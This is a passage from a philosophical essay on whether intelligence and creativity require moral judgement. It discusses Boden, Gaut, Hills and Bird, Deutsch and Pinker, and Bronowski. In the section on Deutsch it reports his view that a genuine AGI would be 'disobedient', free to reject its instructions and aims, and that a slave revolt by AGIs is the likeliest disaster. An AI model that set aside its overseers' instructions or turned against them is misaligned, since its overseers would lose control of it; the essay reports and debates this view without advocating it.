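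Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that health, schooling and jobs matter to researchers because people value them. That is true, but the reply already allows for it, since Jensen's standard refers to *important* spheres. A more serious worry is that a test may help cause what it predicts. If a school gives its best teachers to the high scorers, the scores will predict exam results even if they measured nothing to begin with. This casts doubt on some of the evidence, but probably not all. Doctors also use cognitive tests to help detect the onset of dementia, and it is hard to see how the way schools assign teachers could account for that.

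The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want values to influence which tasks researchers choose and how much evidence they demand. A score used to decide which school a child attends needs stronger evidence than one in a puzzle magazine, because a mistake would do more harm. Once researchers have made those choices, however, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think they should judge results only by what helps to find the truth.

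### Is general intelligence worth having?

Most of this debate assumes that intelligence is good. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions that assumption. He suspects that people value general intelligence highly because they judge success by what it produces, such as technology. He proposes judging success by how long living things survive instead. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence. Birds with relatively large brains die less often, but large-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. The animals that survived the asteroid strike 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Humans have invented several ways to cause their own extinction, mostly within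 the last century. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks, because it sets one species, humans, against a whole group of related species, and our own ancestors were also alive 450 million years ago. Klotz concedes that we notice the ancient lineages that survived and overlook the equally unintelligent ones that died out. He also concedes that survival is only one possible measure of success, and preferring it is itself a value judgement.

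His paper is still useful here because it separates the survival value of intelligence from its usefulness for other ends and from its moral worth. Someone can agree that humans are the most generally intelligent species and still wonder whether their intelligence is good for them. So when we call someone intelligent, we approve only of how well they do a certain kind of thing. We approve of a burglar in the same way when we call him skilful, though we may wish he couldn't do it.

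### From the definer's values to the machine's

Suppose that the thick-concept argument succeeds. It is tempting to continue it like this:

1. Nobody can define or measure intelligence without relying on values.
2. Therefore intelligence is value-laden.
3. Therefore anything intelligent has values.
4. Therefore anything intelligent has some kind of morality.

The third line doesn't follow from the second. Calling intelligence value-laden means that people rely on their own values when they decide what counts as intelligent, and implies nothing about the values of the thing they are judging. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's own comparison with health shows this. Gardeners who call a tomato plant healthy may be thinking partly of what they want from tomatoes, but the plant doesn't want anything. Similarly, the designers of HELM care about abusive language, but a system could detect it perfectly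 without caring about it.

The fourth line moves from values to morality without support, whereas Allen Wood's argument at least had a premise from Kant to justify that step. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li do say that "ethical values" determine what counts as intelligence, but they use the phrase for any view about which actions are worth taking or which outcomes are worth bringing about. An engineer who prefers fast translations to polished ones holds an ethical value in this sense. So the argument doesn't show that even the definer's values must be moral.

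Some thick concepts do apply only to things that have values. Nobody is kind without caring about other people, at least a little. Whether a thick concept requires values therefore depends on what it describes. Whether "intelligent" is more like "healthy" or more like "kind" depends on which abilities we include. If we include recognising cruelty, then an intelligent being must have some moral competence. But it might not be moved by the cruelty it recognises, and others might not be entitled to hold it responsible. Anyone who wants intelligence to require moral motivation or moral agency has to add those to the definition too, and justify adding them.

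*Unsocial Intelligence* shows what such a reason might look like. As an alternative to the instrumental view, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could include working out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that was intelligent in this way could object to its instructions. They present this definition as a choice rather than a discovery about what intelligence has always been, and say the choice depends on whether we want machines that are completely subservient or that help us decide what to pursue. Somebody who wanted subservient machines could accept the whole thick-concept argument and still prefer the instrumental definition.

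The argument does show that leaving morality out of a definition is also a choice. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers fall into a trap when they present a goal as purely technical although it depends on social or ethical considerations, and gives universal intelligence, the measure that Legg and Hutter formalised, as an example. The criticism is partly fair. Legg and Hutter did try to keep the tester's culture out of the test, but they chose to measure how much reward an agent collects, not how well it judges which rewards are worth collecting. That suited their purpose of comparing very different agents. But a hospital choosing a system to run its queue might reasonably refuse to call a system intelligent if it couldn't see why a woman with sepsis should go first. Legg and Hutter's reasons may be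 good, but someone with a different purpose could reject their definition without being mistaken about any fact.

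## Does creativity require moral judgement?

"Creative" is also a compliment, and most definitions of creativity require some kind of value. The philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". If that value has to be partly moral, a being that couldn't tell good from bad might be unable to create anything except by luck, and if general intelligence requires creativity, it couldn't be generally intelligent either. Each step of this argument is open to doubt, and most of the doubts concern the word "valuable".

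### What kind of value?

Boden's other two conditions, novelty and surprise, don't require moral judgement. An idea need only be new to the person who has it, so Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that she links surprise to three ways of thinking. We can combine old ideas, as when somebody first imagined a horse with wings. We can explore the possibilities that existing rules allow, as Dickens did when he used seven adjectives to describe Scrooge. Or we can change the rules, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key.

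Boden's definition also requires value, but Hills and Bird (2018) point out in *Creativity Without Value* that she doesn't defend this condition. Psychologists mostly use a shorter definition, novelty plus value, and describe value as usefulness, effectiveness or fitness for the task. These are evaluative judgements but not moral ones, since a forged passport can be useful even if making it was wrong. The value condition is usually justified by examples like a random string of letters, which may be new but which nobody would call creative. A definition has to exclude such strings, but it can do so without requiring moral value.

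### A new instrument of torture

Philosophers often test the value condition with the example of a torturer who designs a new version of the rack that causes more pain for longer. Many people would call the design creative, perhaps reluctantly, but it is hard to see what is valuable about it.

David Novitz denies that a torturer's original design for a new machine is creative. Pearson (2020) reports in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* that Novitz calls such inventions "ingenious destructiveness" instead. This preserves the link between creativity and goodness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of denial ad hoc, because "evil creativity" is not a contradiction in terms. The denial also makes creativity depend on things that seem irrelevant to it. If a physiotherapist found the torturer's drawings, turned down the force and used the machine to treat bad backs,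 Novitz would apparently have to say that the design became creative only then, even though the torturer's ideas were just as original before she found them.

Berys Gaut's solution is that a creative thing must be good of its kind. The new rack is good *as a method of torture*, although it isn't good. The psychologists Arthur Cropley, David Cropley and James Kaufman had earlier proposed that a harmful product is creative if it achieves its maker's purpose, and they applied this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gaut objected that if somebody had foiled the attacks, they would no longer have counted as creative, even though the planning would have been the same. His own view avoids this problem because a plan has to be good only as a plan. Paisley Livingston, who also ties creativity to the maker's purpose, claims that creative failures always make some progress towards it, as the early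 failures of aviation did. Pearson points out that Livingston doesn't consider Gaut's example of a foiled plot, which fails completely and can still be called creative.

Hills and Bird go further and drop the value condition. In their example, the new rack fails because it kills people too quickly. It is bad for the victims, bad as a rack, and useless to the torturer. They say that inventing it could still have taken creativity. They add that everything belongs to several kinds, so Gaut has to say which kind matters. The failed rack is bad even as the kind of thing its maker had in mind, which is the obvious kind to choose.

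| | What a creative thing needs, besides being new | A new rack that works | A new rack that kills too quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novitz** | It must not be bad | Not creative | Not creative |
| **Livingston** | It must serve its maker's purpose, at least in part | Creative | Creative only if it gets part of the way |
| **Gaut** | It must be good of its kind | Creative | Not creative, if we judge it as a rack |
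| **Hills and Bird** | It must come from the imagination | Creative | Creative |

Three of the four positions allow that an instrument of torture can be creative, and they disagree only about whether it has to work. Hills and Bird seem right to me that a rack that fails can still be creative. One of their other examples is Gottlob Frege, who spent years trying to derive the truths of mathematics from logic, but whose system contained a contradiction. His failure was useful because it inspired Bertrand Russell, but Frege would have been just as creative if he had never published the work.

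Their other arguments are more uneven. They say that we can recognise creativity without assessing value at all. Their example is the Britannia Bridge of 1850, whose engineer used two rectangular iron tubes to increase the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. We can see that this was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or whether the railway benefited the island of Anglesey. That is true, but we are impressed partly because the bridge carried trains, and this is a judgement of value in Gaut's sense.

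They also argue from the people who have the ideas. William Herschel discovered Uranus and infrared radiation, and he also thought that the Sun was cool and inhabited. The same powerful imagination produced all of this, so it would be odd to call it creativity only when he was right. Pearson objects that we call people creative because of what they make, and that it doesn't follow that everything they make in the same way is creative. This is a fair objection to the argument about Herschel, but it doesn't affect the rack, because we can judge the rack creative without knowing anything else about the torturer.

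Pearson tries to save the value condition by locating the value in the onlooker's response. He thinks that anything we call creative has given us a pleasant, or at least positive, surprise, close to wonder or curiosity. A horrible invention may do this and still be bad overall. As evidence, he cites research that curiosity was one of the main emotions that led Americans to follow news coverage of the 2001 attacks. But people can be curious about a disaster without finding any value in it, just as a patient wants to see the results of a scan. Even if Pearson is right, the only value left is an onlooker's moment of interest, which has no moral content.

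### Who has to recognise the value?

Even if Novitz is right that harmful things can't be creative, it doesn't follow that creators need moral faculties, because Novitz's condition applies to the product. A chemist who neither knows nor cares about right and wrong could invent a better water filter, and the filter would meet the condition. Whoever wants to call the filter creative has to judge whether it is harmful, just as whoever calls something "intelligent" applies their own values.

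A defender of Novitz could reply that creativity is a lasting trait rather than a single success. On this view, a creative person is disposed to produce new things that are good, and someone who couldn't tell help from harm would soon produce something bad. This argument is better, but it supports only a practical need for moral judgement, and only in fields where ideas can easily hurt people. A pure mathematician could work for decades without having to consider whether a result was harmful.

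Another argument for including value comes from Immanuel Kant's remark that "there can also be original nonsense". Many theorists conclude that creativity must be originality plus value. Hills and Bird reply that the remark shows only that originality isn't enough for creativity, not that it also requires value. If the nonsense has no content, like the random letters, nobody used any imagination to produce it, which is enough to explain why it isn't creative. If it has some content, perhaps it is creative, though only slightly.

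They also doubt that Kant made the argument. A few pages after the remark, he writes that genius needs taste to discipline it, "clipping its wings", and that an artist who must sacrifice some of either should sacrifice genius. This suggests he thought genius could produce nonsense on its own. He puts aesthetic judgement in charge of the imagination, although he might have been expected to choose morality.

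### Choosing, and standing by the choice

Hills and Bird accept that judgement usually matters to the quality of creative work, because creativity tends to produce valuable things only when people have good examples to learn from and enough judgement to pick out their best ideas. In a companion paper, *Against creativity*, they argue that being more creative often conflicts with producing something of value. Other philosophers think judgement is part of creating itself. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard draws on Monroe Beardsley's account of how artists work. In this account, an artist has an idea, looks at how it fits with what is already on the canvas, and keeps or rejects it, repeating the process until she decides the work is finished.

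The torturer does the same. He may sketch ten racks and throw away nine because they are too slow to build, too easy to escape from or too quickly fatal. He needs evaluative judgement to arrive at the tenth, but none of his standards is moral. If creating involves selecting, then creativity requires evaluative judgement. Concluding that it also requires moral judgement takes an extra premise, as it did in the argument about beings that set their own goals.

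In some kinds of creative work, choosing between ideas requires moral judgement. A novelist who wants readers to forgive a character for betraying her brother has to know roughly what people can forgive. Someone designing a new way to allocate donated kidneys has to see that it would be unfair to give them to whoever shouts loudest. Creativity in these fields requires moral competence in the same way that composing requires the ability to hear pitch. It doesn't require moral motivation, since the novelist might understand forgiveness very well and never forgive anybody.

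Responsibility is a more promising way to connect creativity with morality. Snowflakes are new and beautiful but not creative, and neither is the pattern a snowboarder unknowingly leaves on a hillside. Gaut and several others conclude that only an agent can create. Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that a thing must come from the right kind of process to count as creative. They also say that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we shouldn't praise those who aren't responsible for what they do. Being fit for praise and blame sounds a lot like moral agency, so if creators must be responsible agents, perhaps they must be moral agents too.

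Brainard accepts that creators must be responsible but says this responsibility isn't moral. She takes one model for it from Gary Watson, who holds that an action is attributable to a person if it reveals what that person stands for. A scientist who proposes a careless hypothesis reveals something about herself as a scientist. We may think less of her work, but we needn't blame her as we would if she had faked her results. Someone could be responsible in this sense for every hypothesis she proposed without being capable of moral wrongdoing.

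Susan Wolf's account, which Brainard also uses, comes closer to making morality a requirement for creativity. Wolf thinks we can properly praise or blame only people who perceive and appreciate the world about as well as we do. In her example, a psychopath fails this test because he lacks empathy and so can't see what other people see. If praise for creativity requires the same kind of self, a psychopath can't be creative in the full sense, and creativity requires something like a moral faculty.

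I don't think the argument supports so strong a conclusion, given another of Wolf's examples. She says that our opinion of El Greco should change if we learned that an eye defect had prevented him from seeing how elongated his figures were. The defect matters because the elongation is part of what we admire in the paintings. A psychopath who writes fugues can hear everything in them that we hear, so his lack of empathy is no reason to withhold praise for them. It would be a reason if he wrote a play about grief and couldn't see what was sad about it. Like the kidney example, Wolf's test therefore implies that some creative work requires moral perception and some doesn't.

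Philosophers have also asked whether creativity requires a particular motive. Matthew Kieran thinks the best kind of creativity requires valuing creative work for its own sake, which would make it a virtue. He cites experiments such as one in which children drew less creative pictures when offered a prize. Gaut replies that in another study, psychology students thought of more creative titles for short stories when they were paid, and that Paul McCready said he worked on human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to clear his debts. More importantly, somebody who gives to charity only to impress his friends isn't being generous, but somebody who paints only to become famous can still be creative. Kant's prudent shopkeeper, who acts from self-interest, could be creative too. Even if creativity did require the motive Kieran describes, a torturer might also love his work for its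 own sake.

### What people think machines lack

Some researchers connect creativity to general intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, considers the ability to create new explanations central to both. In *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence*, Moruzzi (2020) proposes the more modest hypothesis that AI systems can become creative only by developing features that they also need for general intelligence. If that were true and creativity required moral judgement, machines would need moral judgement for general intelligence too.

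Moruzzi drew on a September 2019 survey at the University of Nottingham, which included an online questionnaire that 203 people completed and two one-hour focus groups of ten people each. Respondents rated two paintings and two music clips without knowing that an AI system had made one of each. They then answered general questions about AI and art. An optional question asked them to explain how likely they thought AI was to replace human artists within ten years, and most of the 176 who answered it were sceptical that AI could become creative. They said that it lacked experience, knowledge of context, flexibility, feelings, intentions, unpredictability and the ability to evaluate its own work. One complained that an AI system cannot judge whether what it has made sounds or looks good.

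Several of these, such as flexibility, knowledge of context and self-evaluation, are also things researchers were trying to build into general AI, and Moruzzi takes this as partial support for her hypothesis. Her second, more tentative hypothesis is that people might not consider even a generally intelligent machine creative, because they would still want it to have human qualities such as feelings and charisma.

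About 53 per cent of respondents said that AI could be creative, but 90 per cent would rather buy a painting by a human than one by an AI system, and 93 per cent said the same of music albums. In the blind comparison, 41 per cent called the human painting creative or very creative, against 29 per cent for the AI painting. The figures for the music clips were 35 per cent for the human one and 20 per cent for the AI one. But the comparison used only one pair of paintings and one pair of clips, so these results may reflect those particular works more than any general difference between humans and machines.

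The survey is weak evidence about creativity itself, as Moruzzi acknowledges. The sample was small and unrepresentative, two-thirds of the questionnaire's respondents had an academic background, and she concedes that surveying non-experts may be the wrong way to test her hypothesis. It also concerned the AI of 2019, before most people had used a system that could write a passable poem on request. At best it shows what people believed was missing. Even so, it is informative that moral judgement isn't on the list. The closest published reply says that AI could never have an artist's empathy.

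Brainard, writing in the summer of 2023, considers much more capable systems, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. She grants that they produce new things. When she asked ChatGPT for a sentence that nobody had written, it produced one about two unicorns dancing under a sky of cotton candy. She argues that creative work always has epistemic value, meaning that the creator gains something like knowledge or understanding. A carpenter who makes a doll's house by following a plan to the letter isn't being creative, however beautiful the result, whereas one who works out the design as she goes discovers something. Brainard allows that language models may pass this test as well, since they learn.

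She thinks they fail the agency condition. ChatGPT wrote her a rather good sonnet in praise of cheese, but it had never tasted cheese, and the sonnet didn't reveal anything that ChatGPT stood for. She also adds a condition of her own, curiosity, which is a motivation to pursue knowledge and similar goods. She thinks they fail this too, since they write about cheese because somebody asked them to.

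Part of this case is out of date. Brainard relies partly on a report by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" and didn't review its answers critically unless a user asked it to. Many later models work through intermediate steps and correct themselves before they answer, which looks more like Beardsley's artist at the canvas. The argument about what a system stands for depends less on the technology of 2023, and it isn't obvious what would settle it. But neither of the things that Brainard finds missing is moral. A system could be intensely curious and have commitments of its own without having a conscience, just as a torturer could be curious and would probably be worse for it.

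### Are creative people less honest?

Some psychologists have reported that creative people behave worse than others, which we might not expect if creativity required moral motivation or even usually came with it. In *The Dark Side of Creativity* (2012), Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely described five experiments in which people could cheat for money. Those with more creative personalities tended to cheat more, and so did people whom the experimenters had first prompted to think creatively. Gino and Ariely's explanation was that creative people are better at inventing justifications for what they want to do.

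Gino and Scott Wiltermuth then reported the reverse effect in *Evil Genius?* (2014), finding that people who had cheated on one task did better on later creativity tests. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted that paper in 2023 over problems with its data, so it does not support the idea that dishonesty makes people more creative. The 2012 paper is separate, but it shares an author with the retracted one, so it is weak evidence by itself.

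Lynne Vincent and Jack Goncalo suggest a different mechanism in their chapter of *The Ethics of Creativity* (2014), edited by Moran, Cropley and Kaufman. They link dishonesty to creative identity, because people who think of themselves as creative may feel entitled to break rules. If so, the effect depends on self-image and might not appear in a society that didn't treat its artists as special.

Even if it were well established that creative people cheat more, this would bear only on the claim that creativity and good behaviour usually go together. It wouldn't show that creative people are worse at telling right from wrong. If Gino and Ariely's explanation were correct, it might suggest the opposite, because a good excuse has to look morally acceptable, and someone who didn't know moral standards would be bad at making one.

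### When morality needs creativity

Moran and colleagues are more interested in how creativity and morality *should* go together. They point out that new financial products contributed to the recession that began in 2008, and that social media services have eroded people's privacy. They want innovators to think harder about who might get hurt. In one sense this means that creativity requires morality, in the way that driving requires consideration for cyclists. But this is a claim about what creative people ought to do, and it assumes that they can create without doing it, since otherwise they wouldn't need the warning.

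The same collection discusses moral creativity, which means finding new options in ethical problems. Robert Sternberg wrote a chapter on creativity in ethical reasoning, and Qin Li and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi wrote one on moral creativity. According to the introduction, more of this creativity would be useful because old rules may not fit new situations. For example, when people rent out rooms to strangers through a website, it may be unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong, and the rules for hotels may not cover it.

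Suppose two patients in the overcrowded hospital need the last monitored bed. A nurse who sees only two options has to decide which patient to fail. A more imaginative nurse remembers that the recovery room beside the operating theatre has a monitor and is staffed until midnight. She needed creativity to find the second bed, as well as moral competence to see that both patients had a claim to one.

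Cases like this suggest that acting well sometimes requires creativity. This is the converse of the claim that creativity requires morality, and it could be true even if that claim were false. The nurse's idea came from knowledge of the building and a willingness to use a room for an unusual purpose, so a manager who wanted to hide the overcrowding from inspectors could also have thought of using the recovery room.

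## Would a machine that creates new explanations have to reason about morality?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks a machine that creates new explanations would have to reason about morality. In his view, a machine with real general intelligence would be a person, and we would owe it rights and hold it to moral standards as we do each other. He bases his argument on how new knowledge arises, so he doesn't have to assume that creative work must be valuable.

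### Deutsch's argument

The fullest version is in Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He filled in some of the steps in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published as a podcast in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. In outline, the argument runs:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create explanatory knowledge, which means coming to understand why things are as they are.
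2. People create such knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and any other thinker must do it in basically the same way.
3. Nobody can know in advance which ideas will solve a new problem, so a thinker must be able to consider and question any idea.
4. A thinker's aims are ideas too, so it must be able to question and change them.
5. Choosing between aims is a matter of morality.
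6. Therefore a general intelligence has to reason about morality, and it is a person in the same sense as we are.

The account of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at theories and then look for mistakes in them, rather than deriving theories from observations. Deutsch thinks that people learn almost everything this way. Somebody who sees a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and pack it with dry kindling has to guess what he is trying to do before she can copy him. Her first guesses will probably be wrong. Changing how likely she thinks each guess is won't help if the right one isn't among them, so she has to be able to invent new ones.

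Deutsch thinks that any limit on a machine's thoughts will eventually stop it from finding a solution. He asked Pinker to suppose that engineers in 1900 had built a machine to work out how to generate plenty of electricity by 2000, but had made it unable to think about uranium. The machine would never have invented nuclear power, and nobody in 1900 would have seen the restriction as a problem.

He then applies this to aims. "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, and people create and improve them during an inquiry. In his book *The Fabric of Reality*, quoted in The Millennial Star's *What is Morality?*, he supports this by arguing against utilitarians who reduce morality to satisfying preferences. We choose our preferences, he says, and we give moral explanations for changing them. If a master preference controlled all these changes, that preference itself could never change.

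### Obedient AI and disobedient AGI

Deutsch considers today's AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) almost opposites. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that an AI must do what its programmers tell it to, but that nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, because anyone who could would already have the answers they wanted from it.

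Deutsch's favourite example is chess. He says that programmers have improved chess engines since 1948 by confining them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. Unlike a person, a chess engine can't decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, to invent a new game, or to refuse to play. Deutsch thinks this inability is what makes it good at chess. He describes ordinary programs with an old acronym, TOM ("Totally Obedient Moron"), and offers DATA ("Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application") as the aim of AGI research. A thinker that is disobedient in this sense doesn't have to be rebellious, and may follow an instruction because it agrees with it.

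Suppose the hospital's engineers train their queueing system until it always puts patients with sepsis first. Deutsch told TNO that a machine like this resembles a well-trained dog. The machine carries out other people's moral judgements and makes none of its own. Children also get their first moral rules from other people, but they can later find fault with those rules, which is the difference that matters to Deutsch.

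Deutsch has since put more weight on the choice of aims. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he now says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we recognise general intelligence in people from the history of what they chose and why. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model would show general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. So although he denies that anyone can test for AGI as they would test ordinary software, he accepts that a machine's achievements could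 persuade him.

### Can an obedient machine create knowledge?

In 2022 Deutsch denied that any existing program created explanatory knowledge. When TNO's interviewer mentioned that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch said he thought the programs only matched the properties of chemicals with those of bacteria. In similar cases, he said, programmers had supplied the important knowledge, perhaps without noticing, by telling the machine which data were relevant.

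This is harder to say about the mathematics of 2026. In October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a modest share are both correct and new, a machine has discovered things that its programmers didn't know and so couldn't have put in.

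Deutsch could reply that a proof needn't explain anything, and that the machine's proof might not. In 1976, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, about how many colours a map needs, by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. This established that the theorem was true but gave little idea why. But other proofs do show why a theorem is true, and Deutsch would need a separate reason to think that an obedient machine could never find one of those.

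He could also say that people had chosen the problem, but this reply would weaken his argument more than the other one. If a machine can create new explanations while working on somebody else's problem, then creating explanations doesn't require choosing one's own aims, and the third step of his argument no longer leads to the fourth. He could still predict that obedient machines will eventually get stuck, like the one that couldn't think about uranium, but that would be a claim about how far such machines can go, not about what explanation is.

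### Are goals a matter of morality?

Citing Hume, Pinker objected that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker grants that a creative machine might need to be free to think about anything, but asks why it would also need to be free to want anything. Deutsch answers that "goals are a matter of morality." Pinker replies that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a set temperature, and nobody thinks it has a morality.

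Deutsch says that a thermostat isn't creative, and that creative systems face conflicts between goals. A machine looking for a source of electricity in 1900 would have to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy. To do that, it would need values and the ability to change them.

He is right that a thermostat is a poor model of a scientist, but his example doesn't include a moral choice. An engineer deciding between steam and solar power has to judge which is more promising and when to give up on it. These are evaluative judgements, like those of the torturer who throws away nine sketches of a rack. The engineer could make them without asking who will get the electricity or who will dig the coal.

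The disagreement is partly about the word "morality". In *ep 261 objective morality ii*, Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains Deutsch's ideas, treats it as covering the question "What should we do next?" In this sense, a safe-breaker deciding whether to drill the lock or blow it up is already reasoning about morality, so it isn't surprising that a creative machine would have to do so too. But the safe-breaker may never wonder whether he should be robbing anybody. If morality is about what could justify guilt or blame, Deutsch needs a further premise to show that a creative machine must reason about it.

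Deutsch could make a better argument. A thinker that can question any idea can ask whether its whole project is worth pursuing, and whether the people it will hurt have a claim against it. An engineer who made such thoughts impossible would rule out a range of ideas without knowing what else it included. So if Deutsch is right about explanation, a general intelligence must at least be able to learn to reason morally. This links intelligence to moral competence, but the machine might never use that ability.

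Deutsch's argument about changing preferences adds little to his case. If a woman gives up hunting because she has come to think it cruel, Deutsch would say that she has changed her preferences for a moral reason. Hume could say that she disliked cruelty all along and had only now noticed it in hunting. Several ordinary preferences, each of which could give way to the others, would be enough for Hume's explanation, so it doesn't require a single master preference that never changes.

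Pinker also suggests that a machine could produce a new melody or a new cure on request, and that it would never crave freedom unless somebody had programmed it to. Deutsch says he wouldn't call such a machine general. This defends his claim, but largely by definition. We would still need a name for a machine that cured diseases without ever questioning the task, and Pinker thinks we should build tools of this kind.

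### Is whatever creates explanations a person?

Calling something a person usually implies that we have obligations to it and that it is responsible for its actions. Deutsch believes both are true of AGIs. He told Pinker that making them do huge computations for us would be slavery, and that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to lead to disaster.

Pinker asks whether such a machine would feel anything. Deutsch thinks feeling comes with generality, because brains only compute, and a computer can carry out any computation a brain can. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, he says, you wouldn't notice. Pinker replies that nobody *else* would notice, but for you it might be like falling asleep. He doubts that anyone can settle the question. The moral claim about slavery therefore depends largely on a theory of consciousness that doesn't follow from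 anything Popper said about how knowledge grows.

The claim that AGIs would be answerable is easier to defend. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, writing in the same book as Deutsch, doubted that robots could make credible promises, because software that people can copy and restore has little to fear from punishment. Deutsch replies that a copy needs hardware to run on, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its hardware and other possessions with it. Courts could also fine the AGI. More importantly, he says, the idea that we keep promises mainly out of fear of punishment effectively denies that we are moral agents.

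If he is right, an AGI would be answerable for its actions because it could understand an objection to them and change its aims as a result. Reproaching the hospital system with the complaints setting is pointless because a reproach can't alter the setting, but it might lead a machine that could revise its own aims to change them.

### Does criticism lead to good aims?

Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, and he says they could be as dangerous as humans. Being able to criticise an aim doesn't guarantee that anyone will do so, or that the aim will improve if they do.

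In his own account of prehistory, for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors had brains that could create new explanations, but they used this ability mainly to learn and pass on traditions. Adults trained children so thoroughly that the children became unable to want anything new, and the only morality was obedience. He calls the content of these people's thoughts "monstrously inhuman". If he is right, a thinker and everyone it knows can have everything that general intelligence requires and still live by terrible values.

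Modern scientists have also served terrible ends. Deutsch mentions that Japan made biological weapons during the Second World War and used them on China. The people who developed them were presumably capable of conjecture and criticism, at least in microbiology. Deutsch argues that forcing creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes people worse at handling unforeseen difficulties. That may be true of a society over centuries, but a weapons laboratory has to solve only a few problems before the war ends.

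A defender of Deutsch can reply that people also make mistakes in physics, and that they correct moral mistakes in the same way. Popper thought that we can't derive values from facts. Conjectures and Refutations' *Sam Harris, Popper and Morality* (2013) explains that people can judge the same facts differently. Deutsch (2002) argues in *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?* that it doesn't follow that morality must lie outside reason, as some people conclude. On Popper's view, physicists don't derive their theories from facts either. Hall says that morality is as objective as physics or mathematics, and adds the rule that we should never destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

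This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral views are beyond criticism. A man who thinks that nobody may sell his children, but that he may sell his neighbour's, has to explain the difference. He can see the problem without an experiment, just as mathematicians correct each other without experiments.

But the person who makes a moral mistake is often not the one who suffers from it. An engineer with a false theory of bridges sees his bridge fall down, while a slave owner with a false theory of who matters may become rich, and the people best placed to correct him are the ones he refuses to hear. Criticism can improve his morals only if somebody makes him listen, so it depends on a decent social arrangement that criticism alone can't produce. Physicists who start with different theories can also use an experiment to choose between them, but it is much less clear what would lead two careful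 critics who started with different values to agree.

Deutsch thinks we would have to bring up an AGI, much as we bring up a child, within what Popper called "traditions of criticism", the customs that let people attack each other's ideas without wrecking their society. He doesn't expect solitary reflection to make it moral. He estimates that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. Even if that is right, the estimate is about children, who are born with human feelings and needs. An AGI that learned differently might take less from the same upbringing.

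### Bronowski on the values of science

The mathematician and broadcaster Jacob Bronowski thought that traditions of criticism have moral content of their own. Bronowski (1958) argues in *Science and Human Values* that the findings of science are ethically neutral but the activity of science isn't. The book grew out of what he saw in the ruins of Nagasaki in 1945, according to *Textual analysis*, a set of course notes on it.

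He starts with truthfulness. In a 1953 lecture quoted by Today in Science History, he says that solitary animals could not have had astrophysics, history or even language. We build knowledge together, so we have to be able to trust each other's word. Scientists must also be independent enough to disagree and tolerant enough to put up with disagreement. From independence and tolerance he derives other values, including free speech, justice, honour and human dignity.

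The norms of science could be moral values, or they could be rules of method, like washing the test tubes. The sociologist Robert Merton thought they were both. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he says that scientists follow them because they work and because they believe them to be right. Henry Cavendish, for example, failed to communicate important discoveries, and Aldous Huxley wrote that we feel such a man to be "selfish and anti-social", which is a moral criticism that people don't make of a chemist for having dirty test tubes.

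Merton's evidence shows how scientists feel about the norms, but a machine might follow them without the feeling, as Kant's shopkeeper gives honest change out of self-interest. Tolerance looks like a means to an end. *Jacob Bronowski's principle of tolerance* holds that the best degree of tolerance is the one that turns out to have produced the fastest scientific progress. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Jones quotes in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, insisted that science can allow only limited dissent. If both are right, scientists should tolerate each other about as much as their work requires.

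The later items on Bronowski's list are harder to derive. The staff of a germ-warfare laboratory could be truthful, independent and tolerant with each other, and this would probably improve their research. But it wouldn't protect the prisoners they experimented on, who aren't colleagues. To derive the dignity of everybody from how scientists treat each other, Bronowski needs the premise that people outside the laboratory matter too.

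Scientists don't always treat even their colleagues impartially. Merton describes how ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck, signed a manifesto in 1914, after which scholars on both sides of the war accused the enemy's scientists of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton argues that such accusations presuppose the norm of impartiality, since bias is a disgrace only to people who think science should be impartial. That is a fair point about science as an institution, but the episode also shows that eminent scientists can break its rules.

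### Could the community be moral instead?

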